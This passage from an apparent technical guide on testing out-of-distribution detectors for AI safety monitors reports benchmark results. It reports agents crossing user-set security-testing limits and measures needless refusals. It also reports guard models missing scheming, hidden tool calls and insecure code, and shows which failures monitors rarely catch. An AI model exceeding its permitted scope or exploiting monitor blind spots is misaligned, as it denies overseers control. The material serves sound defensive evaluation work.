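| Controlling | Subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour | 1,499 | 7.8% |

In the first four rows, the prompts differ from those in training. In the last three, the prompts are familiar and only the responses are new.

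The last column comes from a leakage audit. Feng and colleagues gave a language model a description of each failure and had it check samples of the training and test data. It found the failure in 93% to 100% of the test conversations and in very few training conversations. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to the checking model's mistakes. They also found that the test conversations overlap with the training data in length and reading difficulty, so neither measure is enough to identify the failures.

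The controlling set is the weakest part of the audit. If 7.8% of the labelled training data really matched, that would be about 6,600 conversations. The training set contains deliberately harmful responses to prompts from the same source, so some overlap is plausible. A guard model trained on that set also caught a far larger share of the controlling conversations than of any other withheld failure.

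MOOD doesn't remove these behaviours from the pretraining text, which must contain plenty of flattery and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that guard models learn which behaviour is harmful mainly from post-training. The claim that the test sets are OOD therefore applies only to the instruction and safety data.

### Results on the withheld failures

For each monitor, Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of them. They then measured recall, the share of each unsafe set that scored above the threshold. To add an OOD detector to a guard model, they summed the two scores:

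S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so no OOD data influenced the choice. One detector used perplexity and the other used the Mahalanobis distance between activations. With Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, the results were:

| Recall (%) | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
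|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
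| Average of the seven withheld failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. The last row excludes them, which lowers every figure but increases the benefit of adding both detectors from 6.9 to 7.9 percentage points.

No method that Feng and colleagues tried flagged as much as 20% of the conversations with either kind of tool deception or with insecure code. The highest rate was 14.7%, on hidden tool calls, from a model prompted to rate how well each conversation followed a set of principles. The guard model flagged 0.6% of the missing-tool conversations and none of the insecure code, compared with 1% of the familiar safe conversations. These three failures involve tools and code, so they are the closest to what agents do.

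Perplexity missed them partly because it averages over all the tokens, which hides a few strange ones, as with the wrong currency code. In one example, a user orders a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Mahalanobis distance, which here measures how far a conversation's activations are from the familiar data, added little for sycophantic and controlling conversations. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations from a guard model and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe, and that the sycophantic and controlling ones lay near the same line.

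Feng and colleagues also report that adding OOD detection helped more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. This holds for the Qwen2.5 models, where a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 36.7% and a 32-billion-parameter guard without a detector averaged 36.0%. With the largest Gemma model, both detectors raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Loosening the threshold can also achieve much of the gain. When the Gemma 2 9B guard was allowed to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its average rose to 44.1% without any detector.

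### More kinds of failure in training

Commercial guard models learn from many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, which might make OOD detectors unnecessary. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a guard on the normal training set plus six of the seven failures, then tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six guards, each trained on one of those six failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any of these six guards flagged it.

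With Gemma 2 9B, the guard trained on all six extra failures caught 81.6% of the scheming conversations, against 58.4% for the separate guards. It also caught more hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%). It did worse on jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%) and caught only 1.9% of the insecure code. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied training data helps with some failures but is not dependable.

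The comparison favors the six separate guards. Each may flag 1% of the familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%. Varied training may therefore help more than these numbers suggest, although other methods could still improve considerably on the result for insecure code.

### Harmless but unfamiliar conversations

A monitor could reach high recall on MOOD's seven failures by flagging everything unfamiliar. To measure how often monitors flag safe conversations just because they are unfamiliar, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 familiar, well-behaved conversations into Swahili. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

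| Monitor | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector correctly flagged the Swahili conversations as OOD, but an operator who blocked every flagged conversation would have cut off nearly all Swahili speakers. After Feng and colleagues added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, the share of Swahili conversations flagged fell to 7.6%, while average recall on the unsafe sets stayed at 44.8%. They take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms after checking that the conversations are harmless.

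So few examples can have such a large effect because Mahalanobis distance is scaled by the variance of the training data in each direction. Suppose 10,000 clean conversations have mean 0 and variance 1 along one direction, and Swahili conversations lie at 100. Each Swahili conversation then has a squared distance of 10,000. Adding 20 of them to the training data barely moves the mean but raises the variance to about 21, so the squared distance of the next one falls to about 480. The score of anything else far out in the same direction falls by a similar factor, whether it is harmless or not.

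The repair may therefore make the detector less sensitive to harmful conversations in Swahili. MOOD has no test set of these, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether it does. The guard model's rate of 0% is also ambiguous, because the model may have understood the Swahili conversations or may label anything in Swahili safe. A builder who repeats this test should translate some unsafe conversations too.

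The Swahili conversations also share one obvious feature, which makes them easy to learn from a few examples. A shop's harmless novelties are more varied, including new products, reworded tool replies and photographs pasted in by customers. Someone has to notice each kind, confirm that it is harmless and add examples. The repair shows that this can take little work for one uniform kind of novelty, although the remaining 7.6% is well above the intended 1%.

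### Requests outside an agent's scope

If an agent has a narrow job, its operator can define OOD requests by what the agent is allowed to do rather than by what the model was trained on. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) treats any request outside this scope as OOD and tries to detect it from the model's hidden activations. Under this definition, a request can be OOD even if the model would answer it perfectly.

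Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well agents refuse such requests without a separate detector. They wrote instructions for 21 agents, including a bank assistant and a scheduler for medical appointments, and gave each agent three sets of questions:

- **In scope:** 50 questions per agent, written by ChatGPT-5. Three human annotators had to agree that each one was within the agent's scope.
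- **Direct:** 3,351 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects.
- **Disguised:** the same exam questions, rewritten by a language model to look like part of the agent's job.

For example, a direct question asks for 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction. The disguised version presents this as classifying a "mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit. The results in English were:

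| Model | In scope, accepted | Direct, refused | Disguised, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

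All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Lei and colleagues combine the three figures into one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average refusal rate. Llama-3.3's refusal rates average 37.0%, giving it a score of 53.9%. An agent that accepted everything or refused everything would score zero. The separate figures are more useful for choosing a safeguard, since Claude 3.5 Haiku has a combined score of 60% even though it rarely refused direct questions.

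The direct questions would be an easy test because a detector could recognise them by their list of answer options. The disguised questions remove much of this clue, but their labels are less certain. Lei and colleagues used a second model to check whether each disguised question kept its original content, and about 98.6% did. But a question with the same content may no longer be one the agent's instructions forbid. For example, an accounting question reworded for a bank's agent might fall within that agent's scope, so people should check a sample of the disguised questions against the instructions.

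Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect whether an agent refuses a request. Lei and colleagues gave a human resources agent a disguised question that it was known to accept, then tested it on the other questions. With Llama-3.3, refusals fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for direct questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. A test that starts a new conversation for every request would not detect this drop.

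Any remedy must also be tested on the in-scope questions, because it can make a model refuse them too. Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each request to focus on the original instructions. Llama-3.3 then refused 85.4% of the disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of the in-scope ones. With the same reminder, Gemma-3 27B accepted only 37.1% of the in-scope questions, down from 73.7%.

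An agent can also leave its scope through its own actions, even when the request is permitted. *ScopeBench* (2026) covers agents that test computer systems for security weaknesses within limits set by the user. When the only way to reach the goal crossed those limits, the agents crossed them in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

### Safety labels on long runs

MOOD scores finished conversations, but an agent may make dozens of tool calls before it finishes. *PASTABench* (2026) argues that a monitor for such runs should recognise whether danger is building, raise the alarm before harm becomes irreversible, and identify the risk correctly.

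*BraveGuard* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf guard models, including some made for agents, averaged 38.8% accuracy on long runs by agents that operate computers, below the 50% expected from a coin flip. Guard models trained on such runs reached 82.4%. In *OSGuard* (2026), the best safeguard judged 79.9% of single actions correctly but did much worse on actions taken from full, risky runs. Adding it to an agent did not change the share of tasks the agent completed safely. A test of isolated actions can therefore make a monitor look much better than it will be in use.

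*UniGuard* (2026) withholds data in a similar way to MOOD. It trained a small guard model on generated data that contained no written policies, then tested it on data that included runs paired with a policy each run might violate. It also tested the model on *ATBench* (2026), a set of long tool-using runs in formats the model had not seen.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 2,500 runs, averaging 14.7 turns, and counts needless refusals separately from correct ones, which helps to measure the drawbacks of a cautious agent. But all of these benchmarks label runs by safety or compliance, and a safe run can still be unfamiliar. To score an OOD detector on them, a builder would need to add a second label for novelty.

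### Faults in long runs

*TrajAD* built its dataset, TrajBench, by injecting faults into correct runs. It changed one step in each run and had a language model write the rest to be consistent with the error. Some changes made the agent's reasoning or tool call wrong, some added useless steps, and others removed a necessary tool while the agent carried on. Each of the 31,742 faulty runs is paired with a correct one, and the position of the change labels the first wrong step. People who reviewed 500 examples agreed with that position 94.5% of the time.

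The pairs make comparison precise, but a model wrote what happened after each fault. Like the edited sensor readings for the lander, these records may differ from what a real agent would have produced. This can matter a great deal, since in the tests for *Dream2Discern* most of the checked runs succeeded once the agents continued from an edited step.

*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead collected 31,264 runs in which agents actually used the tools, and labelled faults that arose naturally, such as ignoring an error message or writing to an outside system before resolving an ambiguity. Nearly all the runs passed their final check, but 9.3% of those that passed contained a fault, and a benchmark that labelled runs only by outcome would have counted these faulty runs as normal.

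Language models without special training flagged 42% to 50% of the test runs, although only 14.8% were faulty. A detector that Liu and colleagues trained on the labelled runs flagged 18.2% and caught 81% of the faulty ones, so about a third of its alarms were false. It kept its advantage when they trained it without the runs from one of the six agent models. This is a useful OOD test because operators often replace the model behind an agent, but the tasks still came from the same collection.

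### Changing an agent's environment

A change to an agent's environment can count as new even when the model's training data are unknown. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) define novelty relative to a successful run. For example, an agent may save a file in a folder, assuming it can write there. If the folder later becomes read-only, the plan that worked before will fail, even though the model has probably read about read-only folders many times.

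Their program, AGNI, works on tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer. It uses GPT-5.5 to find such assumptions and change the environment so that one of them no longer holds. It leaves the instructions and the final check unchanged. AGNI keeps a change only if the old solution fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 solves the changed task at least once.

Singh and colleagues used 345 pairs of original and changed tasks to test how well seven models adapt. On the pairs from Endless Terminals, one of their three task collections, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, but the comparison with other models may favour it because it also selected the tasks.

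The pairs could also test OOD detectors, with original runs labeled ID and changed runs labeled OOD. The builder would have to check whether the change affected each changed run, because an agent that saves its file elsewhere never encounters the read-only folder. The onset should be the first tool result that differs because of the change.

AGNI's checks exclude changes that leave no evidence for the agent to find, which would include the payment tool that switches from cents to euros and still reports success. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes disruptions that are harder to notice. Tools disappeared, failed or returned distracting results in 327 retail tasks, and agents were especially vulnerable when a failure gave no explicit error signal. A detection test made only of visible errors would therefore leave out some of the most harmful cases.

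### Assembling a test for one agent

None of these datasets would fully test a particular shop's agent, so its builder should combine the methods. The builder can use the agent's logged runs as the reference distribution and hold out later runs for testing. Requests outside the agent's scope should match the style of real customers' requests, so that a detector can't identify them by an exam format.

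Changes to the tools need live runs on a test copy of the shop, where a refund that is €3,960 too large harms nobody. One change could make a tool return an error, and another could make it report success while doing the wrong thing. The test set should also include harmless changes, such as a reworded reply or a new language, along with some harmful requests in that language.

Each run then needs separate labels for whether anything changed, whether the request was in scope, and whether the agent caused harm. In the cents-and-euros case, the harm label has to come from the account balance.

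## Adding cases near the boundary

Cases far outside the reference distribution are easy to make. A tester can multiply gravity by ten, or ask a shop's agent for help with a tax return, and many detectors will raise an alarm. The changes an agent meets in use may be much smaller, such as a slightly worn joint or a request just outside what the shop supports. A test set of mostly far cases gives little information about how large a change must be before a detector raises an alarm.

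### How an average hides near cases

Suppose a detector's scores for ID cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and its scores for OOD cases follow one with mean d, both with variance 1. A larger d means that the OOD cases look less familiar to this detector. Subtracting a random ID score from a random OOD score gives a normal variable with mean d and variance 2, and AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive:

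AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below x. The table also gives the share of OOD cases that score above 1.645, a threshold that 5% of ID cases exceed.

| d | AUROC | OOD cases that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% |

If 90% of the OOD cases in a test set have d = 4 and 10% have d = 0.5, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.998 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.96. A detector that guessed at random on the near cases would still score 0.95. Raising the AUROC on the near cases from 0.64 to 0.76 would add only 0.01 to the overall AUROC.

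With this threshold, the alarm goes off for half of the OOD cases when d = 1.645. The test set has no group of cases at that distance, so its results can't show where the alarm starts to become reliable. To find out, a builder has to test at several distances and report the results for each separately.

### A severity sweep

Mittag and colleagues ran such a test in LunarLander with their dynamics-scaling fault, which enlarges every movement of the lander. They scored 20 disturbed runs at each of five severities with PEDM, the ensemble of forward models:

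| Severity σ | Size of movements | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 times normal | 0.608 | 69.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.30 times normal | 0.714 | 56.4% |
| 0.4 | 1.60 times normal | 0.826 | 39.7% |
| 0.6 | 1.90 times normal | 0.882 | 28.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.20 times normal | 0.927 | 17.0% |

With OOD as the positive class, a threshold that detects 95% of the disturbed steps at the lowest severity also flags 69.5% of the clean ones.

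In the benchmark's main results, PEDM has an AUROC of 0.927 on this fault. That figure and two other published metrics match the last row exactly, so the main results probably used a severity of 0.8, which more than doubles every movement. A builder who read only the main results would greatly overestimate how well PEDM detects the fault when movements grow by 15%.

AUROC rose by 0.106 between severities of 0.1 and 0.2, but by only 0.045 between 0.6 and 0.8, although the second interval is twice as wide. A severity grid should therefore have more points at the low end, where the results change fastest. The sweep covers only one fault, one detector and one policy, and more severe faults aren't always easier to detect. In Pong, for example, stronger blur was harder for an ensemble to detect.

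### Near and far images

Image-classification researchers have reported near and far cases separately for several years. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of benchmarks, near sets differ from the in-distribution images only in content, while far sets also differ obviously in style. For a classifier of handwritten digits, for example, small pictures of clothing on a similar background are near cases.

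Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, extended the comparison to about 40 methods. They note that most of the OOD sets in earlier research belong in the far group. The table gives AUROC for four detectors on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Detector | What it measures | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | The classifier's outputs after simplifying its activations | 0.782 | 0.957 |
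| Maximum softmax probability | The probability of the classifier's favourite class | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ViM | Activations and outputs together | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Distance to the closest training images | 0.711 | 0.902 |

A builder who looked only at the results on far cases would choose ViM over the simple probability, even though the simple probability did better on near cases.

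Some of the gap between the columns comes from how the researchers formed the groups. With 1,000 varied classes, they could not easily judge which OOD images were similar in meaning, so they put the image sets on which detectors did poorly in the near group. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, they grouped the sets by content instead. There, the simple probability scored 0.803 on near cases and 0.778 on far ones, which included digits, textures and scenery.

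The same reversal occurs with text. Abbas and colleagues found that, with online comments as the familiar data, the energy score, another measure based on a classifier's outputs, missed 96% of maths problems, which were the far cases, but only 70% of film reviews. A detector may therefore score a case as familiar even when a person would consider it far away, so a builder should record how each case differs from the familiar data and then measure how hard it is to detect.

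The source of the images also matters, because if near cases come from a new dataset, a detector can separate them by style alone, as it could with GEM's test sets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by searching ImageNet's own validation set for mistakes. The search found 655 images that belonged to none of the 1,000 classes, such as one of a Denison barb, a small fish, that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. These images came from the same collection as the familiar ones, so detectors could make little use of differences in source.

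Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors with one strong classifier. When accepting 95% of familiar images, the best detector for each test set also accepted 1.2% of the OOD images in a set of plant photographs, 16.9% in a harder set called NINCO, and 65.0% in their own set of 655 images. Those 655 images had already fooled ImageNet's original labellers, so they are probably harder than most near-boundary cases. Even so, the results show how much a published error rate depends on the choice of OOD cases.

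### What clean data can't teach a detector

A detector generally can't find the boundary from clean data without near cases. For example, with the normal scores, suppose ID and OOD cases are equally common, but the builder doesn't know whether the OOD scores have mean 4 or 0.5. The threshold with the fewest errors is halfway between the ID mean of 0 and the OOD mean, so it is 2 if the OOD mean is 4 and 0.25 if it is 0.5.

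| Threshold | False alarms | Missed if the OOD mean is 4 | Missed if the OOD mean is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.25 | 40.1% | Under 0.1% | 40.1% |

The clean data are the same in both situations, so a method that learns only from them will choose the same threshold in both. That threshold can't be the best one for both. Knowing the OOD mean would let the method choose the best threshold, but the scores would still overlap. With an OOD mean of 0.5, even the best threshold gets 40% of cases wrong.

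In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a method that learns from ID data can approach the lowest possible error for every OOD distribution in a given family. They proved that no method can do this when the family includes every possible distribution, and that overlap between ID and OOD data can also make this impossible. They also described restricted settings in which it is possible. Builders who claim to detect OOD cases therefore need to specify which kinds.

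Li and colleagues found both obstacles in image classifiers. To measure the overlap, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and OOD images, although an ordinary detector is never trained on the OOD images. On a difficult OOD set, the linear classifier's error stayed above 5% even with the largest network. They call this error irreducible, but a non-linear classifier might have separated some of the images that the linear one got wrong.

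They then measured how much detection would improve if the builder knew what the OOD images would look like. When they kept only the directions in the activations that best separated a particular OOD set from the in-distribution images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made others harder to detect, so a builder needs some idea of the OOD data to choose them in advance.

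Li and colleagues conclude that these detectors measure the wrong thing. They measure whether activations are unusual or whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign, rather than whether an image came from a different source. A network trained to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs, and Mahalanobis distance on its activations reached an AUROC of only 0.537 when dogs were the OOD cases.

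An obvious remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then classified bottles and cans as OOD, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The results from Rozumnyi and colleagues support the point about missing knowledge, but they are more hopeful about overlap. They tested eight vision-language models, which compare an image with written names. One of their detectors computes

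s = A / (A + B)

where A adds up the image's similarity to the 1,000 familiar class names and B its similarity to a list of names for other things. A low s marks the image as OOD. The choice of list made a large difference:

| Names for things outside the 1,000 classes | OOD images accepted, average of eight models |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven other detectors) | 77.8% |
| General dictionary words | 74.6% |
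| Close relatives of each class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the OOD images | 13.8% |

The last row uses the answer key, so no deployed detector could match it. But it shows that the models' activations contain enough information to separate most of these near cases. The detectors mainly lacked a list of what lies just outside the familiar classes.

A list of near cases can therefore improve a detector as well as test it, but a builder needs different cases for each use. The hamster result suggests that a detector trained on unsupported refund requests may recognise little beyond other refund requests, so some kinds of near case should appear only in the test.

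### Near cases for a lander

A test needs cases just outside the boundary and cases just inside it. The first measure how small a fault the detector can find, and the second measure how often it raises an alarm over something unusual but normal.

Suppose a lander's training varied gravity by up to 5% in either direction. The tester runs the saved policy at 4%, 6%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% above normal gravity. The flights at 4% are ID, because training included that value, and the flights at 6% are OOD. These two settings are too similar to expect any detector to separate them well, but they show whether a detector's scores change suddenly or gradually at the edge of the training range.

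As in the tests by Mittag and colleagues, each disturbed flight should have a clean partner with the same random seed. The two flights then differ only in gravity, which makes them a minimal pair. Without the clean flight, it would be hard to tell whether a high score came from the change in gravity or from an unusual starting position.

A tester can find rare but familiar flights in a large collection of clean ones. From 10,000 clean flights, the tester might choose the 100 with the strongest sideways push at the start. The tester should select by a physical feature like this, not by a detector's scores. Selecting the flights that one detector scored as most unusual would guarantee it a high false-alarm rate and favour the other detectors.

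These flights need their own false-alarm rate, because an average hides false alarms on rare cases as easily as it hides missed faults. If a detector flags 60% of the 100 rare flights and 4.4% of the rest, its overall false-alarm rate is only 5%, but an operator in a windy place would get false alarms much more often.

Zhang and colleagues included a similar check in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They added photographs with altered quality or style to the familiar test images, including 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five severities. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so flagging it counts as a false alarm. They report that all current methods found this version of the test significantly harder.

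Ambiguous cases can also cause false alarms. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is unsure which label to give even though the photograph is familiar. Li and colleagues found that detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty distinguished these photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A lander may have the same problem when firing the left engine and waiting would work equally well.

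### Near cases for a shop's agent

Requests have no physical quantity, such as gravity, that a tester can increase in small steps, so the tester has to choose cases based on what the agent's tools can do. Suppose the shop's reference data consist of requests its agent completed correctly, and the agent's refund tool can send money only to the card that paid for the order.

| Request | Type of case | Reason |
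|---|---|---|
| Refund order 1042, because the mug arrived broken | ID, ordinary | The logs contain many like it |
| Refund all 37 items in order 2210 | ID, near the boundary | Rare, but the tool can do it |
| Refund order 1042 to my sister's card | OOD, near the boundary | Plausible, but the tool can't do it |
| Fill in my tax return | OOD, far | It has nothing to do with the shop |

The request about the sister's card differs from an ordinary one by only a few words, so an embedding of the whole text may hardly change. The case is also dangerous because an agent that doesn't notice the limit may refund the original card and tell the customer that the money went to the sister.

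A detector could pass this test by learning that the word "sister" is suspicious. To prevent that, the tester can add a supported request with almost the same words, such as "refund order 1042 to my card, not my sister's." If the detector flags both, it is responding to the word rather than to what the customer wants.

Another kind of minimal pair keeps the request the same and removes a tool. For example, the agent receives an ordinary refund request twice, once with the refund tool and once without it. A detector that reads only the request must give both cases the same score, so its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5. Only a detector that also reads the list of tools or their results can do better.

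For tool results, the tester can use the number of changed fields as a rough severity scale, changing one field in the payment tool's reply, then three, then all of them. The scale is rough because one wrong currency code may matter more than ten reworded labels. The grid should also include harmless changes of each size, such as a new date format, and the Swahili test shows why it should include other languages.

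A language model can quickly generate many candidate requests. Abbas and colleagues generated near cases by putting familiar examples in the model's prompt, because near cases come from the same domain as the familiar data. For far cases, they had the model generate a few examples, then used those to generate more. They filtered out repetitive and low-quality results. A shop would also need someone to check each request against the tools, since the model may generate one that the shop does support.

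When a tester changes something in the middle of a recorded run, the agent has to continue from that point so that the rest of the record shows what it actually does after the change. The tester must then judge the new outcome because, as *Dream2Discern* (Zhang et al.) found, the old label may no longer apply.

### Deciding which side a case is on

Almost any labelling rule gives the same answer for far cases, but the rules conflict near the boundary. For example, Zhang and colleagues treated a blurred photograph of a dog as ID, whereas Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used blurred frames of Pong as OOD cases in their benchmark.

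Mittag and colleagues labelled the data in the severity sweep by source, so a 0.01% change in the dynamics gets the same label as a doubling. As the change shrinks towards zero, the AUROC of any detector must approach 0.5, so a poor score at a tiny severity is not a fault in the detector.

*OpenOOD v1.5* proposes a stricter definition. A distribution counts as OOD only if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the ID distribution has none. This gives a sharp boundary but excludes many cases, including the overlapping distributions that make near cases difficult. For example, a normal distribution with mean 4 is not OOD relative to one with mean 0, because any region that has some probability under one also has some under the other.

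People can also label cases by agreement. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, showed how badly test sets can go wrong when no one checks each image. They inspected 400 random images from each of several common OOD sets for ImageNet and looked for objects from the 1,000 familiar classes:

| OOD test set | Images that contained a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
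| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some errors came from overlapping categories, such as "hayfield" in an OOD set and "hay" in ImageNet. Others came from objects in the background, such as a plate beside a table knife. A perfect detector that accepted 95% of familiar images would also accept about 54% of Species, and each of those Species images would count as a mistake.

Such errors can penalise a better model. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a strong classifier recognised a pole, a familiar class, and the benchmark counted its confidence as an error. A weaker classifier missed the pole and got credit for its uncertainty.

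Mislabelled cases and difficult near cases both lower a detector's score, so the score alone can't distinguish them. SSB-hard is one of the two sets in the near group for ImageNet in *OpenOOD v1.5*. If 41.6% of its images are actually familiar, and a perfect detector scores them like other familiar images, that detector's AUROC on SSB-hard would be 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 0.79. Its average for the near group would then be at most about 0.90, even if the other set had no wrong labels. Some of the gap between near and far results may therefore come from wrong labels.

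Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, the other set in that group, by inspecting each of its 5,879 images themselves. They left out any image that might fit a familiar class under a generous reading. For example, they ruled out photographs of Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet has an orangutan class, even though the scientific name in that class's definition refers only to the Bornean species. This rule makes the labels more reliable by removing doubtful cases, which are often the ones nearest the boundary.

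The same thing happened on a larger scale with *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Rozumnyi and colleagues began with 2,597 images that an earlier project could not assign to any ImageNet class. Two trained annotators judged each image separately, and a third joined them to discuss disagreements. They judged 655 images to be OOD and 962 to be ID, and set aside the other 980 as ambiguous.

Even the firm judgements from the earlier project were often unreliable. The project had marked 474 of the images as definitely outside every class, but the new annotators found a familiar object in 197 of them and confirmed only 205 as OOD. The new labels are probably better, because the annotators had more evidence, including a reverse image search and a language model's description. But both annotators saw the same evidence, so a misleading description could have led them to the same wrong answer.

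A practical way for a shop to label requests is to have three employees decide separately whether the agent's tools and rules cover each one, and to use the labels they agree on. Requests on which they disagree should stay in the test as a separate group. The shop can measure how often the detector flags these requests, but it can't score the flags as right or wrong. If the detector flags nearly all of them, it tends to raise an alarm when coverage is unclear.

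A label can also record loss of competence, such as whether the lander crashed or the customer received the wrong amount, but measuring this near the boundary requires many runs. If crashes rise from 2% to 3%, a tester needs about 3,800 flights at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The right rule depends on the purpose. Source labels suit comparing how sensitive detectors are, agreement suits requests outside an agent's scope, and competence suits deciding when to interrupt the agent.

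### Reporting a curve

A tester can avoid drawing a line through a gradual change by reporting what happens at each severity. The following figures for a lander are invented:

| Size of movements | Flights with an alarm | Flights that crashed | Flights that crashed without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 1.15 times normal | 12% | 3% | 2% |
| 1.30 times normal | 35% | 12% | 7% |
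| 1.60 times normal | 80% | 45% | 6% |
| 2.20 times normal | 99% | 96% | 1% |

If the test contained only the first and last rows, the detector would seem excellent. It would catch 99% of the disturbed flights and raise false alarms on 4% of the clean ones, and only 1% of flights in each group would crash without warning. The most dangerous setting is in the middle, at 1.30 times normal, where the fault is strong enough to cause crashes but often too weak to set off the alarm.

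The labelling rules disagree most in the second row, where the detector flagged 12% of flights and 11% were flagged but landed safely. Source labels count all the alarms in that row as correct, whereas competence labels count most of them as false. The figures on the curve are the same under either rule.

Each point on a curve needs enough cases to be reliable. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that the standard error of a measured rate is at most 1/(2√n) for n independent cases. With their 655 images, the 95% margin is at most 3.9 percentage points. With 100 flights, it is about 10 points, so a difference between 35% and 40% could easily be due to chance. For agents, n should be the number of runs, not steps.

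With only 500 flights, it makes sense to run a few at the extreme severities and most where the alarm rate is changing. A small first sweep can locate that range. The tester should then run new flights for the final figures. They should also test every detector at the same severities, because a grid chosen for one detector may miss the range where another's alarm rate changes.

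## Scoring detectors and setting the alarm threshold

The share of flights that set off an alarm depends on both the detector and the threshold. An operator has to choose the threshold before a fault occurs, so a tester who chooses it after looking at the faults will publish results that no operator can match.

### The protocol

1. Divide the clean runs into separate sets for fitting the detector, setting the threshold and testing. Scores are usually lower on the runs a detector learned from, so a threshold set on those runs causes too many alarms later.
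2. Write down the main comparisons before scoring anything. Fifteen detectors form 105 pairs, and if all fifteen were equally good, about five pairs would still differ at the usual 5% significance level. Mittag and colleagues fixed three comparisons in advance.
3. Choose every setting, including the threshold, without using the OOD test cases.
4. Repeat the test with several random seeds and several separately trained policies.
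5. Score clean runs over the same time steps as the shifted runs.
6. Compute uncertainty intervals over runs, policies or tasks, never over steps.
7. Report the results for each kind and size of shift separately.

Researchers often break the third rule when they set thresholds. Wu and colleagues used the Youden index for the existing detectors that they compared with GEM. This method picks the threshold at which the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by the most. Calculating both rates requires labelled OOD cases.

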